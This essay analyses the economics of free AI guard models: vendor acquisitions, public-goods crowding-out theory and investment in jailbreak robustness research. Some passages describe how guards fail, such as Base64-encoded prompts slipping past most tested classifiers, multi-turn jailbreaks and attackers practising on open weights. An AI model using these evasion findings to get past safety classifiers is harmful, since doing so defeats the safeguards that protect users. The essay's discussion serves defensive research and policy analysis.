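Some small companies release guard models themselves. Zentropi lets anyone download CoPE-B-S1, and companies that don't want to run it themselves can pay Parasail to host it. Musubi, which sells moderation software to online platforms, released PolicyLM. OpenGuardrails published a detection model in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with software for running it.

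Publishing the weights helps a startup that few buyers have heard of. A bank, for example, can test the model on its own messages before talking to a salesperson, and it can keep using the model if the startup closes.

The hosting fees are tiny, however. Parasail would charge about $500 a month to check 100 million messages, so it would need 167 customers of that size to collect $1 million a year. It would also have to pay for its machines out of that revenue before any money could go to Zentropi.

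A company that gives away its guardrail model has to earn most of its money from something else, such as helping customers write policies, handling appeals from banned users, or building models for one customer's needs. Musubi is better placed than a company that has only a classifier, because platforms that try PolicyLM may want its other moderation software. This resembles what Meta or NVIDIA does on a larger scale, except that the paid product is a moderation-related service instead of a chip or a language model.

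Grepture, Ben's employer, divides its product differently. Its gateway checks everything that passes between an application and a language model. Anyone can run the core of the gateway for free, and there is a free hosted plan, but customers must buy the Business plan to scan for toxic content. Although free guard models detect toxic content well, Grepture can charge for the check because customers don't have to install a model, choose a threshold or connect the model to every part of an application.

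### Moving from text to agents' actions

Vendors are also putting more effort into controlling what agents do. In *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (Zorz, 2026), Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, argues that a guardrail for an agent has to sit between the agent and the actions it attempts. Assaraf sells monitoring software, so this is partly a sales argument, but checking an agent's actions does differ from checking its words. A command to refund $5,000 contains no hateful or violent words. To decide whether to allow it, the guardrail needs the size of the order and the amount the agent is permitted to refund.

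Investors have put a lot of money into this work. HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, raised $100 million in September 2026 to expand its runtime security, which protects AI systems in operation. According to Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, it will invest in protecting coding agents. On the same day, AIR Security announced $50 million in funding. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, describes a product that checks an agent's plugins and other tools for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. For example, if a shop installed a parcel-tracking plugin that asked for access to the whole customer database, AIR's product would be meant to detect the request, which would not appear in the custom**messages** that a text classifier checks.

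AIR Security is a new company, so it shows where money is going, not how existing sellers are changing direction. The older guardrail companies show that change more clearly. F5's version of CalypsoAI's product now covers agents' actions and keeps logs for auditors, and Lakera's product gained its agent tier under Check Point. As the theory predicts, these are among the services that free model weights replace poorly.

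Lasso Security fits the prediction less well. The day before the HiddenLayer and AIR announcements, it announced $30 million in new funding and LEAP, a guardrail engine that it says runs on ordinary processors and decides in under five milliseconds. Lasso also sells agent monitoring and testing, but it is still spending money to make the basic check faster and cheaper. A vendor that has to check every step an agent takes needs a detector that is cheap to run, even if it can't charge much for the detector separately.

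Vendors that move to agent security may still face free competitors. Meta's LlamaFirewall already reviews agents' planned actions, and IBM's Granite Guardian checks tool calls. Agent Security Index lists 102 products, of which 42 are open source. The open-source share is larger outside the guardrail category (37 of 85) than within it (5 of 17).

### Other explanations for the acquisitions

Free guardrail models may have pushed some guardrail startups to sell themselves to larger companies. But the startups also had other competitors, and the larger companies had other reasons to buy them.

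One explanation is that customers prefer to buy security from a single supplier. When Palo Alto Networks completed the Protect AI deal, Anand Oswal, who runs its network security business, said that customers were asking for one partner to secure all their AI systems. Eric Moore of Leidos, a government contractor, also welcomed having "a single vendor". Palo Alto Networks chose these quotations for its own press release, and Leidos was a partner of both companies, so they are weak evidence of what customers generally want. The explanation is still plausible, because each additional supplier brings another contract, dashboard and security review.

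This explanation fits Check Point and F5 better than Harvey. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, describes a company that sells legal software to more than 3,000 organisations and is hiring engineers to develop its own models. Harvey built the first of these on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It was willing to use free weights, yet it still bought a guardrail company. It may have wanted the engineers, or close control of software that handles confidential legal documents.

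Filters from the cloud providers are another possible cause. A company that runs its chatbot on Amazon, Microsoft or Google can switch on a filter in the same account, and Amazon's steep price cut in December 2024 made this more attractive. A startup selling a basic text filter would therefore have struggled even if Meta had never released a guard model.

Demand for agent security could explain the high prices even if the sellers' businesses were not weak. Check Point described Lakera as a security platform for AI agents, and it might have needed years to build one itself. If demand was the main reason for the sales, the startups sold because buyers made generous offers, and the free classifiers had little to do with it.

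The sale prices are not enough to determine whether free models reduced the value of guardrail companies. Suppose Check Point expected Lakera to add $400 million to Check Point's value, and Lakera would have been worth $240 million on its own. If the two companies split the difference, the price would be $320 million. If free models had reduced Lakera's independent value by a quarter, to $180 million, an even split would give $290 million. Both prices are close to the published estimate of $300 million.

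Executives' public remarks don't help much either, because someone selling a product or a company has little reason to mention that customers can download a substitute. Neither Oswal nor Ian Swanson, Protect AI's chief executive, mentioned free guard models when the sale was completed. Ben writes that LLM Guard "quickly became the default answer" for developers who wanted guardrails, and argues that it was expensive to run well. He comes close to admitting that a paid product had to compete with a free one, but he wrote this after the free one had stopped.

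In Agent Security Index, larger companies own or have acquired 6 of the 17 guardrails (35%), compared with 22 of the other 85 agent-security products (26%). If free guard models were driving the sales of guardrail companies, the share should be higher for guardrails. It is, but the difference amounts to one or two companies, which could easily be chance. The comparison is also rough because the other categories contain plenty of free software too.

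Better evidence would come from the vendors' records of which customers left and what they used next. The explanations predict losses in different places:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Free weights | Companies with their own engineers stop paying for standard harm filters soon after a good free model comes out |
| Cloud filters | Companies leave for the filter of the cloud that already runs their chatbot |
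| Preference for suites | Companies leave for a supplier of their other security products, even when its filter is less accurate |
| Demand for agent security | Few customers leave, and revenue from agent products grows much faster than revenue from filters |

Customers who need languages or tasks that free models handle badly would make a useful comparison group. Llama Guard 4 works best in English, so vendors should have lost more English-language customers than Finnish ones after its release. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and should have narrowed that difference. A cloud provider's price cut would affect both groups if its filter worked equally well in both languages. Comparing the two groups' renewal rates before and after each release would therefore separate the effect of free models from that of cheaper cloud filters.

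Documents from the sales would also help. If Lakera's directors received several offers while its revenue was growing quickly, free models probably didn't force them to sell. Evidence that customers were demanding discounts and naming Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard as the alternative would suggest that free models did force the sale, even if the company sold for $300 million.

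## Whether free releases raise or lower investment in robustness research

A vendor competing with a free guard model earns less from basic filtering, which leaves it less money for robustness research. But it can also build its research on the free model, which is cheaper than starting from nothing. Both effects can happen at once, so total investment could rise or fall.

Robustness research includes finding new jailbreaks and training detectors to recognise them. Much other guardrail research aims only to classify ordinary harmful text more accurately. A free release could increase one kind and reduce the other.

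### Crowding out and free-riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier can't easily exclude people who don't pay. A defence against jailbreaks comes close to being a public good if it is published, since every vendor can then copy it, but not if a vendor keeps it secret.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analysed what happens when people pay for public goods voluntarily. One result surprised other economists, according to *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007). If a government taxes the givers a fixed amount and spends the money on the good, private gifts fall by the whole amount, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppose ten neighbours each give $100 a year to a park. The town then taxes each of them $30 and gives the $300 to the park. Their preferences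 haven't changed, so each neighbour cuts the gift to $70, and the park still gets $1,000.

Free guard models don't meet the condition for complete crowding out, because Meta paid for Llama Guard itself and didn't tax the vendors. If a rich stranger gave $300 to a park funded by its neighbours' gifts, the neighbours would be better off and would probably cut their own gifts by less than $300, leaving the park with more money. By the same reasoning, a free release should reduce vendors' research spending by less than the release is worth, so total research should rise.

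Crowding out may be incomplete even when the givers do pay a tax. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni found that laboratory subjects who paid the tax cooperated significantly more than the theory predicts, which he took as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. Companies aren't laboratory subjects, but they also benefit from doing research themselves. A vendor that studies jailbreaks gains trained staff and results to show customers, which it can't get by downloading a model from Meta.

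#### A model of shared defence

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied similar reasoning to computer security. In the simplest case, whether a system holds depends on the total effort of two defenders, x₁ + x₂. Defender i gets a value vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

vᵢ P(x₁ + x₂) − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system holds. P rises with effort, but by less and less. Each defender keeps adding effort until another unit would cost more than it gains.

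Suppose that P(x) = x / (1 + x) and each unit of effort costs $1 million. A developer values a working guardrail at $100 million, and a vendor values it at $25 million. The developer would stop when total effort reached 9 units, and the vendor would stop at 4. If both choose at the same time, the developer spends $9 million and the vendor spends nothing. Varian shows more generally that when only total effort counts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free-ride.

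If the developer had done nothing, the vendor would have spent $4 million on research. The vendor now spends nothing, but total research spending has risen from $4 million to $9 million, and the probability that the guardrail holds has risen from 80% to 90%. A study of vendors alone would show only the drop in research.

Even $9 million is too little, because neither company counts the benefit to other users. If those users together value the guardrail at $275 million, its total value is $400 million and the best amount to spend on research is $19 million.

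The result can change if the developer moves first. Suppose the vendor values the guardrail at $36 million and would spend $5 million on research if the developer spent nothing. The developer can spend $9 million and end up with an expected $81 million, or wait for the vendor and end up with $83.3 million. It therefore does better by waiting, and research spending falls from $9 million to $5 million. Meta's lack of a guard release in 2026 would fit this pattern.

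Free-riding is less of a problem when security depends on the weakest part. Suppose a shop's agent reads both emails and web pages, and an attacker can use either. A strong detector for web pages helps little if the email detector is poor. In Varian's model of this case, each party matches the other's effort up to its own limit. A good free detector for web pages would then give a vendor more reason to improve its email detector, so free releases could raise private spending on the areas they don't cover.

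### The budget of a single project

Vendors decide on research projects one at a time, and a fall in prices directly affects each decision. In a hypothetical case, a $1 million research project would win a vendor 30 customers.

| Situation | Income per customer | Total income | Cost of the project | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a free release | $50,000 | $1.5 million | $1 million | Go ahead |
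| Prices fall | $20,000 | $600,000 | $1 million | Drop it |
| Prices fall, but free weights halve the cost | $20,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | Go ahead |

The project breaks even at $33,333 per customer without the free weights and at about $16,667 with them. Between those prices, the vendor goes ahead with a project it would drop without the free weights. Below $16,667, the vendor drops the project with or without them.

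Above $33,333, the vendor would go ahead with or without the free weights, which halve its spending. Unless it spends the savings on another project, its research budget falls by $500,000 while its customers get the same research, so lower spending doesn't always mean less research.

Competition from a free model can also lead a vendor to start a project it would otherwise have skipped. Suppose the vendor already has the 30 customers and would keep 20 of them without doing any research. At $50,000 each, keeping the other 10 brings in only $500,000, so the vendor skips the $1 million project needed to keep them. Then a free guard appears that is as good as the vendor's current product. Without the project, the vendor would lose all 30 customers, because it can't charge for a product that is no better than a free one. With it, the vendor would keep all 30 at $20,000 each, for $600,000. The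 free weights also cut the project's cost to $500,000, so the vendor now does the research.

This works only if customers can tell the product has improved. A buyer can check fairly easily whether a filter blocks ordinary harmful requests, but needs someone skilled at attacking filters to test whether it withstands a skilled attacker. A vendor might therefore spend its money on improvements that show up in a short trial.

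### Research that builds on free releases

The clearest evidence that free releases raise investment is research that used free guard models or their training data. Four months after Meta released Llama Guard, NVIDIA's *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) described new guard models made from it. The researchers wrote that Meta hadn't fully published Llama Guard's training data, and that its taxonomy didn't separate violence from hate, or sexual content in general from sexual content involving children. Their own taxonomy made these distinctions and added a "needs caution" label for ambiguous cases.

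NVIDIA trained its guard on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 11,000 examples. Labelling took far more work. Twelve people produced 86,736 labels for 26,541 conversations, with at least three for each. At a minute per label, that would be over 1,400 hours. Free weights saved NVIDIA the cost of training a guard from scratch, but not this labour. Defending against new attacks involves a similar expense, since someone has to find the attacks. If finding and labelling attacks accounted for $700,000 of the hypothetical $1 million project, the project would lose money even with free training, because it would earn only $600,000.

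On NVIDIA's own test, the stricter of the two new models had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for Llama Guard. But NVIDIA also trained a guard from its own 43B model, which scored 0.89, so it could have done much of this research without Meta. Starting from Llama Guard let NVIDIA get nearly the same score with a model about a sixth of the size.

#### From one free dataset to the next

Free datasets may have helped later researchers more than free weights did. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released its WildGuard model with WildGuardMix, a set of about 92,000 labelled examples, including jailbreaks. According to Stepanov and Smechov, who work for two small companies, researchers at Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University then built on it to make PolyGuardMix, which has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Stepanov and Smechov also trained their own Opir models partly on WildGuard's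 data and a later version of NVIDIA's Aegis data.

Quickium's project to make classifiers for ordinary processors used a free model, Llama Guard 3, as the teacher and took some of its prompts from a free dataset, WildGuardMix. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that a teacher's mistakes can carry over to the classifiers trained on its labels. Llama Guard often failed to flag personal data, and it marked as safe some prompts from collections of deliberately harmful requests. The team corrected the labels on 1,711 prompts containing personal data and about 150 prompts wrongly marked safe, and discarded another 90. Researchers who skip such checks could end up with many guards that share one model's mistakes, and an attack that beats one of them might beat the rest.

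Banks have also paid for research. KakaoBank, an online bank, helped fund *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose researchers worked at the bank and at KAIST, a South Korean university. The project aimed to build a guard that handles the specialist language of finance, medicine and law. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset. A general guard might not flag a request for ways to hide large haircuts, though it may be a request for help with fraud.

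About 65% of ExpGuard's training examples came from existing public sources, including the Aegis data. The team generated the rest, which covered the three fields, from 2,646 technical terms. On the team's specialist test, ExpGuard's F1 for prompts was 93.3%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard. Without the new examples, ExpGuard's score was 85.3%, so they accounted for nearly all of its lead. Removing the examples that people had written for earlier public datasets hardly affected the specialist score but lowered the average on general tests from 85.7% to 81.3%. The free data thus supplied much of ExpGuard's general ability, and the team could concentrate on adding specialist examples. The specialist score probably overstates ExpGuard's ability, since the team wrote the test with the same method as the training data.

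ExpGuard also included some robustness research. The model did only slightly better than WildGuard on specialist requests rewritten as jailbreaks. Choi and colleagues then retrained it with 270 more jailbreaks from the three fields, and it clearly beat every other guard they tested. A bank paid for this research, but the data and model were released for free, so a security vendor could now use them.

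Some experiments are now cheap enough for one person to run. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) tried to catch jailbreaks that build up over a long conversation by giving the guard a short list of the user's messages instead of the full exchange. Kim retrained guards from Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba in about 50 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, which would cost about $100 at $2 an hour. With the best list format, Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of the attacks, up from 54.9% when Kim trained it on full conversations. Llama Guard's detection rate fell from 75% to about 24%.

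But Kim's main test contained only attacks, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Kim also didn't test the guard against attackers who know about the shortened list and could hide part of an attack in the chatbot's replies, which the guard no longer sees. Recruiting such attackers would probably have cost much more than $100.

#### Filling gaps in the free models

ServiceNow, which sells business software, treated free guards mainly as competitors. Its *AprielGuard* (2025) compares existing guards and finds that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma don't detect jailbreaks, and that none of the five model families it lists detects attacks on agents. ServiceNow's new 8B model covers both. The company generated all of the model's training data with language models, and about 28% of the 328,000 examples are attacks. This fits the idea that free products push companies to work on what those products lack.

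*AprielGuard* also says that restrictive licences on some free models and datasets limit what researchers and companies can do with them. These limits mattered little in Quickium's tests, where adding 22,000 prompts licensed only for non-commercial use changed one small model's average F1 by 0.005 and slightly increased its false alarms. They could matter more to a company working on a rarer kind of harm, with fewer datasets to choose from.

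| Work | Main organisations | Free material used | Work on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, by Ghosh and colleagues | NVIDIA | Llama Guard's weights, public prompts | Tested two kinds of jailbreak |
| Distillation recipe, by da Cruz Filho and colleagues | Quickium, Brazilian universities | Llama Guard 3's verdicts, WildGuardMix and other datasets | Left out jailbreak and injection detection |
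| ExpGuard, by Choi and colleagues | KAIST, KakaoBank | Aegis data and other datasets | Tested four kinds of jailbreak and trained on 270 more |
| Defensive M2S, by Kim | KAIST | Guards from Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba | Aimed at attacks spread over a conversation |
| *AprielGuard* | ServiceNow | A free Mistral model, to write examples | Attacks made up 28% of the training data |
| Opir, by Stepanov and Smechov | Knowledgator, Wordcab | Aegis and WildGuard data | Included jailbreak detection |

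These projects show that free releases made some research cheaper, but they can't show that total research rose. Cancelled vendor projects don't produce papers, and a vendor that dropped a jailbreak detector after Llama Guard came out would have had little reason to announce it.

### What a count of models shows

Of the 18 free guard models that Wu and colleagues tested in an August 2026 paper, one came out in 2023, six in 2024, eight in 2025 and three in 2026. They counted each size of a model separately, which can make growth look larger than it was. Counted by family, the figures are one, four, five and two. The list also leaves out several well-known releases, such as Granite Guardian, because it includes only the models they chose to test.

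Fifteen of the 18 models came from Meta, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Alibaba, and the other three came from Ai2, alone or with Carnegie Mellon. None came from a company whose main business is selling guardrails. This is consistent with Varian's prediction that the parties with the most to gain do all the work, but guardrail vendors may be missing because the list includes only models that anyone can download, and vendors usually keep theirs private.

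Training sets grew much faster than the number of models, from about 14,000 examples for the first Llama Guard to 2.8 million for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. This growth is weak evidence of higher spending, because developers now use language models to write and label much of the data. A large training set may cost less to produce than the 26,541 conversations that NVIDIA's team labelled in 2024.

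Counting papers per year would have the same weakness, because Kim's study, which used $100 of computing, and NVIDIA's, which took months of labelling, would each count as one paper. If free models cut the cost of a typical study by 90%, researchers could publish five times as many studies while spending half as much.

Paper counts may also favour benchmark gains over robustness, since they treat both kinds of paper equally. A researcher can retrain a free guard, run it on a public dataset and report a higher F1 within days. Testing it against people who keep changing their attacks takes longer, and the result may be embarrassing if the attacks succeed.

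Wu and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy has improved faster than robustness to at least one old trick, disguising requests with simple codes such as Base64. PolyGuard's 8B model had the highest F1 of the 18 models on prompts overall, 91%, but scored under 5% on the disguised ones. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3, from 2024, had the best score on disguised prompts, 55%. YuFeng-XGuard, a larger model from 2026, scored 48%.

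Even some of those middling scores may be misleading. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored exactly 47.32% on the disguised prompts, as they would if each had flagged everything. The disguised prompts were also a small part of the test, so the exact ranking means little. Still, none of the newer models solved the problem of disguised prompts, which attackers can create with a free website.

### The "false sense of security" criticism

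Free guards could also reduce research by making buyers think they need nothing better. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reported this concern a week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. David Krueger of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, said that open classifiers "can help attackers as well as defenders". Attackers can practise on them in private, and attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, so companies that don't use the free guard could also be harmed.

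Two other researchers in the article thought the release was worthwhile anyway. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "short-term pain" but more robust defences in the long run, because more people could study the classifiers and fix their weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers succeed whether or not the weights are public. He said colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. A free guard can still stop less determined attackers.

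In Varian's model of attackers and defenders, spending depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, which is the price of a unit of effort divided by the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attack continues and the defender has to spend as much as it can.

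Suppose winning is worth $10 to each side, and a unit of effort costs the defender $1 and the attacker $2. At these costs, the attacker gives up. A free release then lets the attacker practise on its own copy of the model, which cuts its cost to 60 cents, while the defender's cost falls only to 80 cents. The attacker now has the advantage and the defender has to spend its whole budget, so research spending rises but security gets worse. If the release had cut the defender's cost to 50 cents instead, the attacker would still have given up. Krueger and Mavroudis differ mainly on which side's costs fall more and how long that takes.

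The criticism is a reason to expect less research only if buyers do become less careful. A company might install a free guard, stop testing its chatbot and cancel its contract with a vendor that funded jailbreak research. Nolan gives no example of a company doing this. Mavroudis pointed out that small companies may find the free model useful because they couldn't have trained one themselves. If such a company had no guardrail before, the free one hasn't replaced any spending, even if it makes the company overconfident.

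Published attacks on a free guard could also increase investment in robustness. Companies that use the guard can learn from these attacks that it is vulnerable, and some may pay for a solution. A vendor can more easily keep attacks on a private product quiet.

### Whether free standards narrow the research

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had a different concern, which Nolan's article repeats from VentureBeat. He warned that the whole industry would risk "short-circuiting broader investigations into the safety needs for AI deployments" if it adopted OpenAI's standards. Research could then shrink even if nobody ran out of money, because people would stop asking what else a hospital or a bank might need.

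OpenAI stressed in its announcement that gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy supplied by the developer using it. A developer who disagrees with OpenAI's definition of harassment can write a different one. When ServiceNow tested the model, it found no default policy and had to provide its own. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* adds that anyone can study and modify the model.

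But writing a good policy is hard, and many buyers will use one that somebody else has written. OpenAI describes defining harmful content as one of the biggest challenges for developers, and it has since released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. These could save a small game company weeks of work. They could also become the standard for teenage safety because they were available first, which is close to what Thickstun feared.

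Researchers have continued to study the needs of particular industries since OpenAI released its model. In June 2025, before the release, *Poly-Guard* tested 19 guards in eight fields and found that different models did well in different fields. LLM Guard, a toolkit its owner has since archived, did best on social media. ExpGuard followed in 2026 with its tests for finance, medicine and law. Two projects can't show whether there would have been more of this research without OpenAI's model.

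Free data may narrow research more than free policies do. Quickium's team wanted to detect leaks of confidential company information, which no public taxonomy covered. They found no public examples to train on, so they included leaks in a broader category for sensitive information. They also had only about 1,300 examples of self-harm, out of some 97,000 prompts. Researchers on small budgets will tend to study the harms in popular datasets when other harms cost far more to study.

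### The missing spending figures

Published papers usually report computing time and dataset size, and sometimes the number of people who labelled the data. These figures cover only part of what the research cost. Kim's 50 hours of computing exclude Kim's own time, and NVIDIA's figures leave out the salaries of the researchers who designed the taxonomy.

Vendors' funding announcements are not much better as evidence of investment in robustness research. HiddenLayer's $100 million can pay for salespeople as well as researchers, and a company may describe almost any engineering work as security research.

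Measuring the effect of free releases would require several years of spending data from both vendors and developers, with work on sorting ordinary harmful text separated from work on jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents. Staff numbers would help, because a company can move ten researchers from one purpose to another without changing its total budget. The data should also include projects that companies considered and dropped, with the reasons, and spending by buyers such as KakaoBank, since a bank may pay for research that its vendor used to do.

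### A study that could settle the question

Even complete budget figures would not be enough to tell whether free releases changed investment, because spending on AI security would probably have grown without them. A study could account for this by comparing robustness research on languages that a free release covers with research on similar languages that it doesn't, before and after the release.

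Suppose that before a free guardrail model is released, companies spend $10 million a year on robustness research in the languages it covers and $4 million in the others. Two years after the release, they spend $13 million and $6 million. Spending has risen by 30% in the covered languages and by 50% in the others. If spending in the covered languages had also risen by 50%, it would be $15 million, so the release seems to have reduced it by $2 million a year.

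The comparison is fair only if spending in the two groups was growing at about the same rate before the release. Developers tend to cover languages with many customers, where research may have been growing faster anyway. The researchers should therefore check spending for several years before the release and match languages by number of speakers, number of internet users and existing research. They should also repeat the comparison for several releases, so that one unusual year doesn't decide the result.

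Companies might also respond to a release by moving researchers from covered languages to uncovered ones. If they shifted $1 million of spending this way, it would fall by $1 million for covered languages and rise by the same amount for uncovered ones. The comparison would then show a $2 million gap even though total spending had not changed. The study should therefore track individual teams and report total spending as well as the difference between the groups.

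Choosing which release to study would be difficult. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, which leaves many others for comparison, but Qwen3Guard came out in the same year and covers 119. Companies would have had little time to react to one release before the other came out. The same method could compare types of harm instead. For example, a release that detects hate speech but not attacks on agents might reduce spending on hate speech detection without affecting spending on agent security. But demand for agent security has grown so quickly that the two would be hard to compare, so a narrower pair, such as two kinds of fraud, would work better.

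The study should also measure robustness directly, because spending can fall without reducing protection if research costs less. Each year, a team of skilled attackers could spend a fixed number of hours trying to break a sample of free and paid guardrails in each language. They would need to adapt their attacks to each product instead of reusing a public dataset. Comparing the results with the spending figures would distinguish several possibilities.

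| Change in covered languages, compared with the others | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Vendors spend less, total spending rises, guardrails get harder to break | Free work replaced the vendors' research and went further |
| Total spending falls, guardrails are as hard to break as before | Research got cheaper |
| Total spending falls, guardrails get easier to break | The release crowded out research that mattered |
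| Total spending rises, guardrails get easier to break | The release helped attackers more than defenders |

Vendors would be reluctant to share their budgets with competitors or academics, and even more reluctant to reveal which attacks worked. A national statistics office could collect the spending figures under the confidentiality rules it already uses for business surveys, and publish only the totals. An independent laboratory would need to run the attack tests, tell each vendor about its own failures first, and give it time to fix them.
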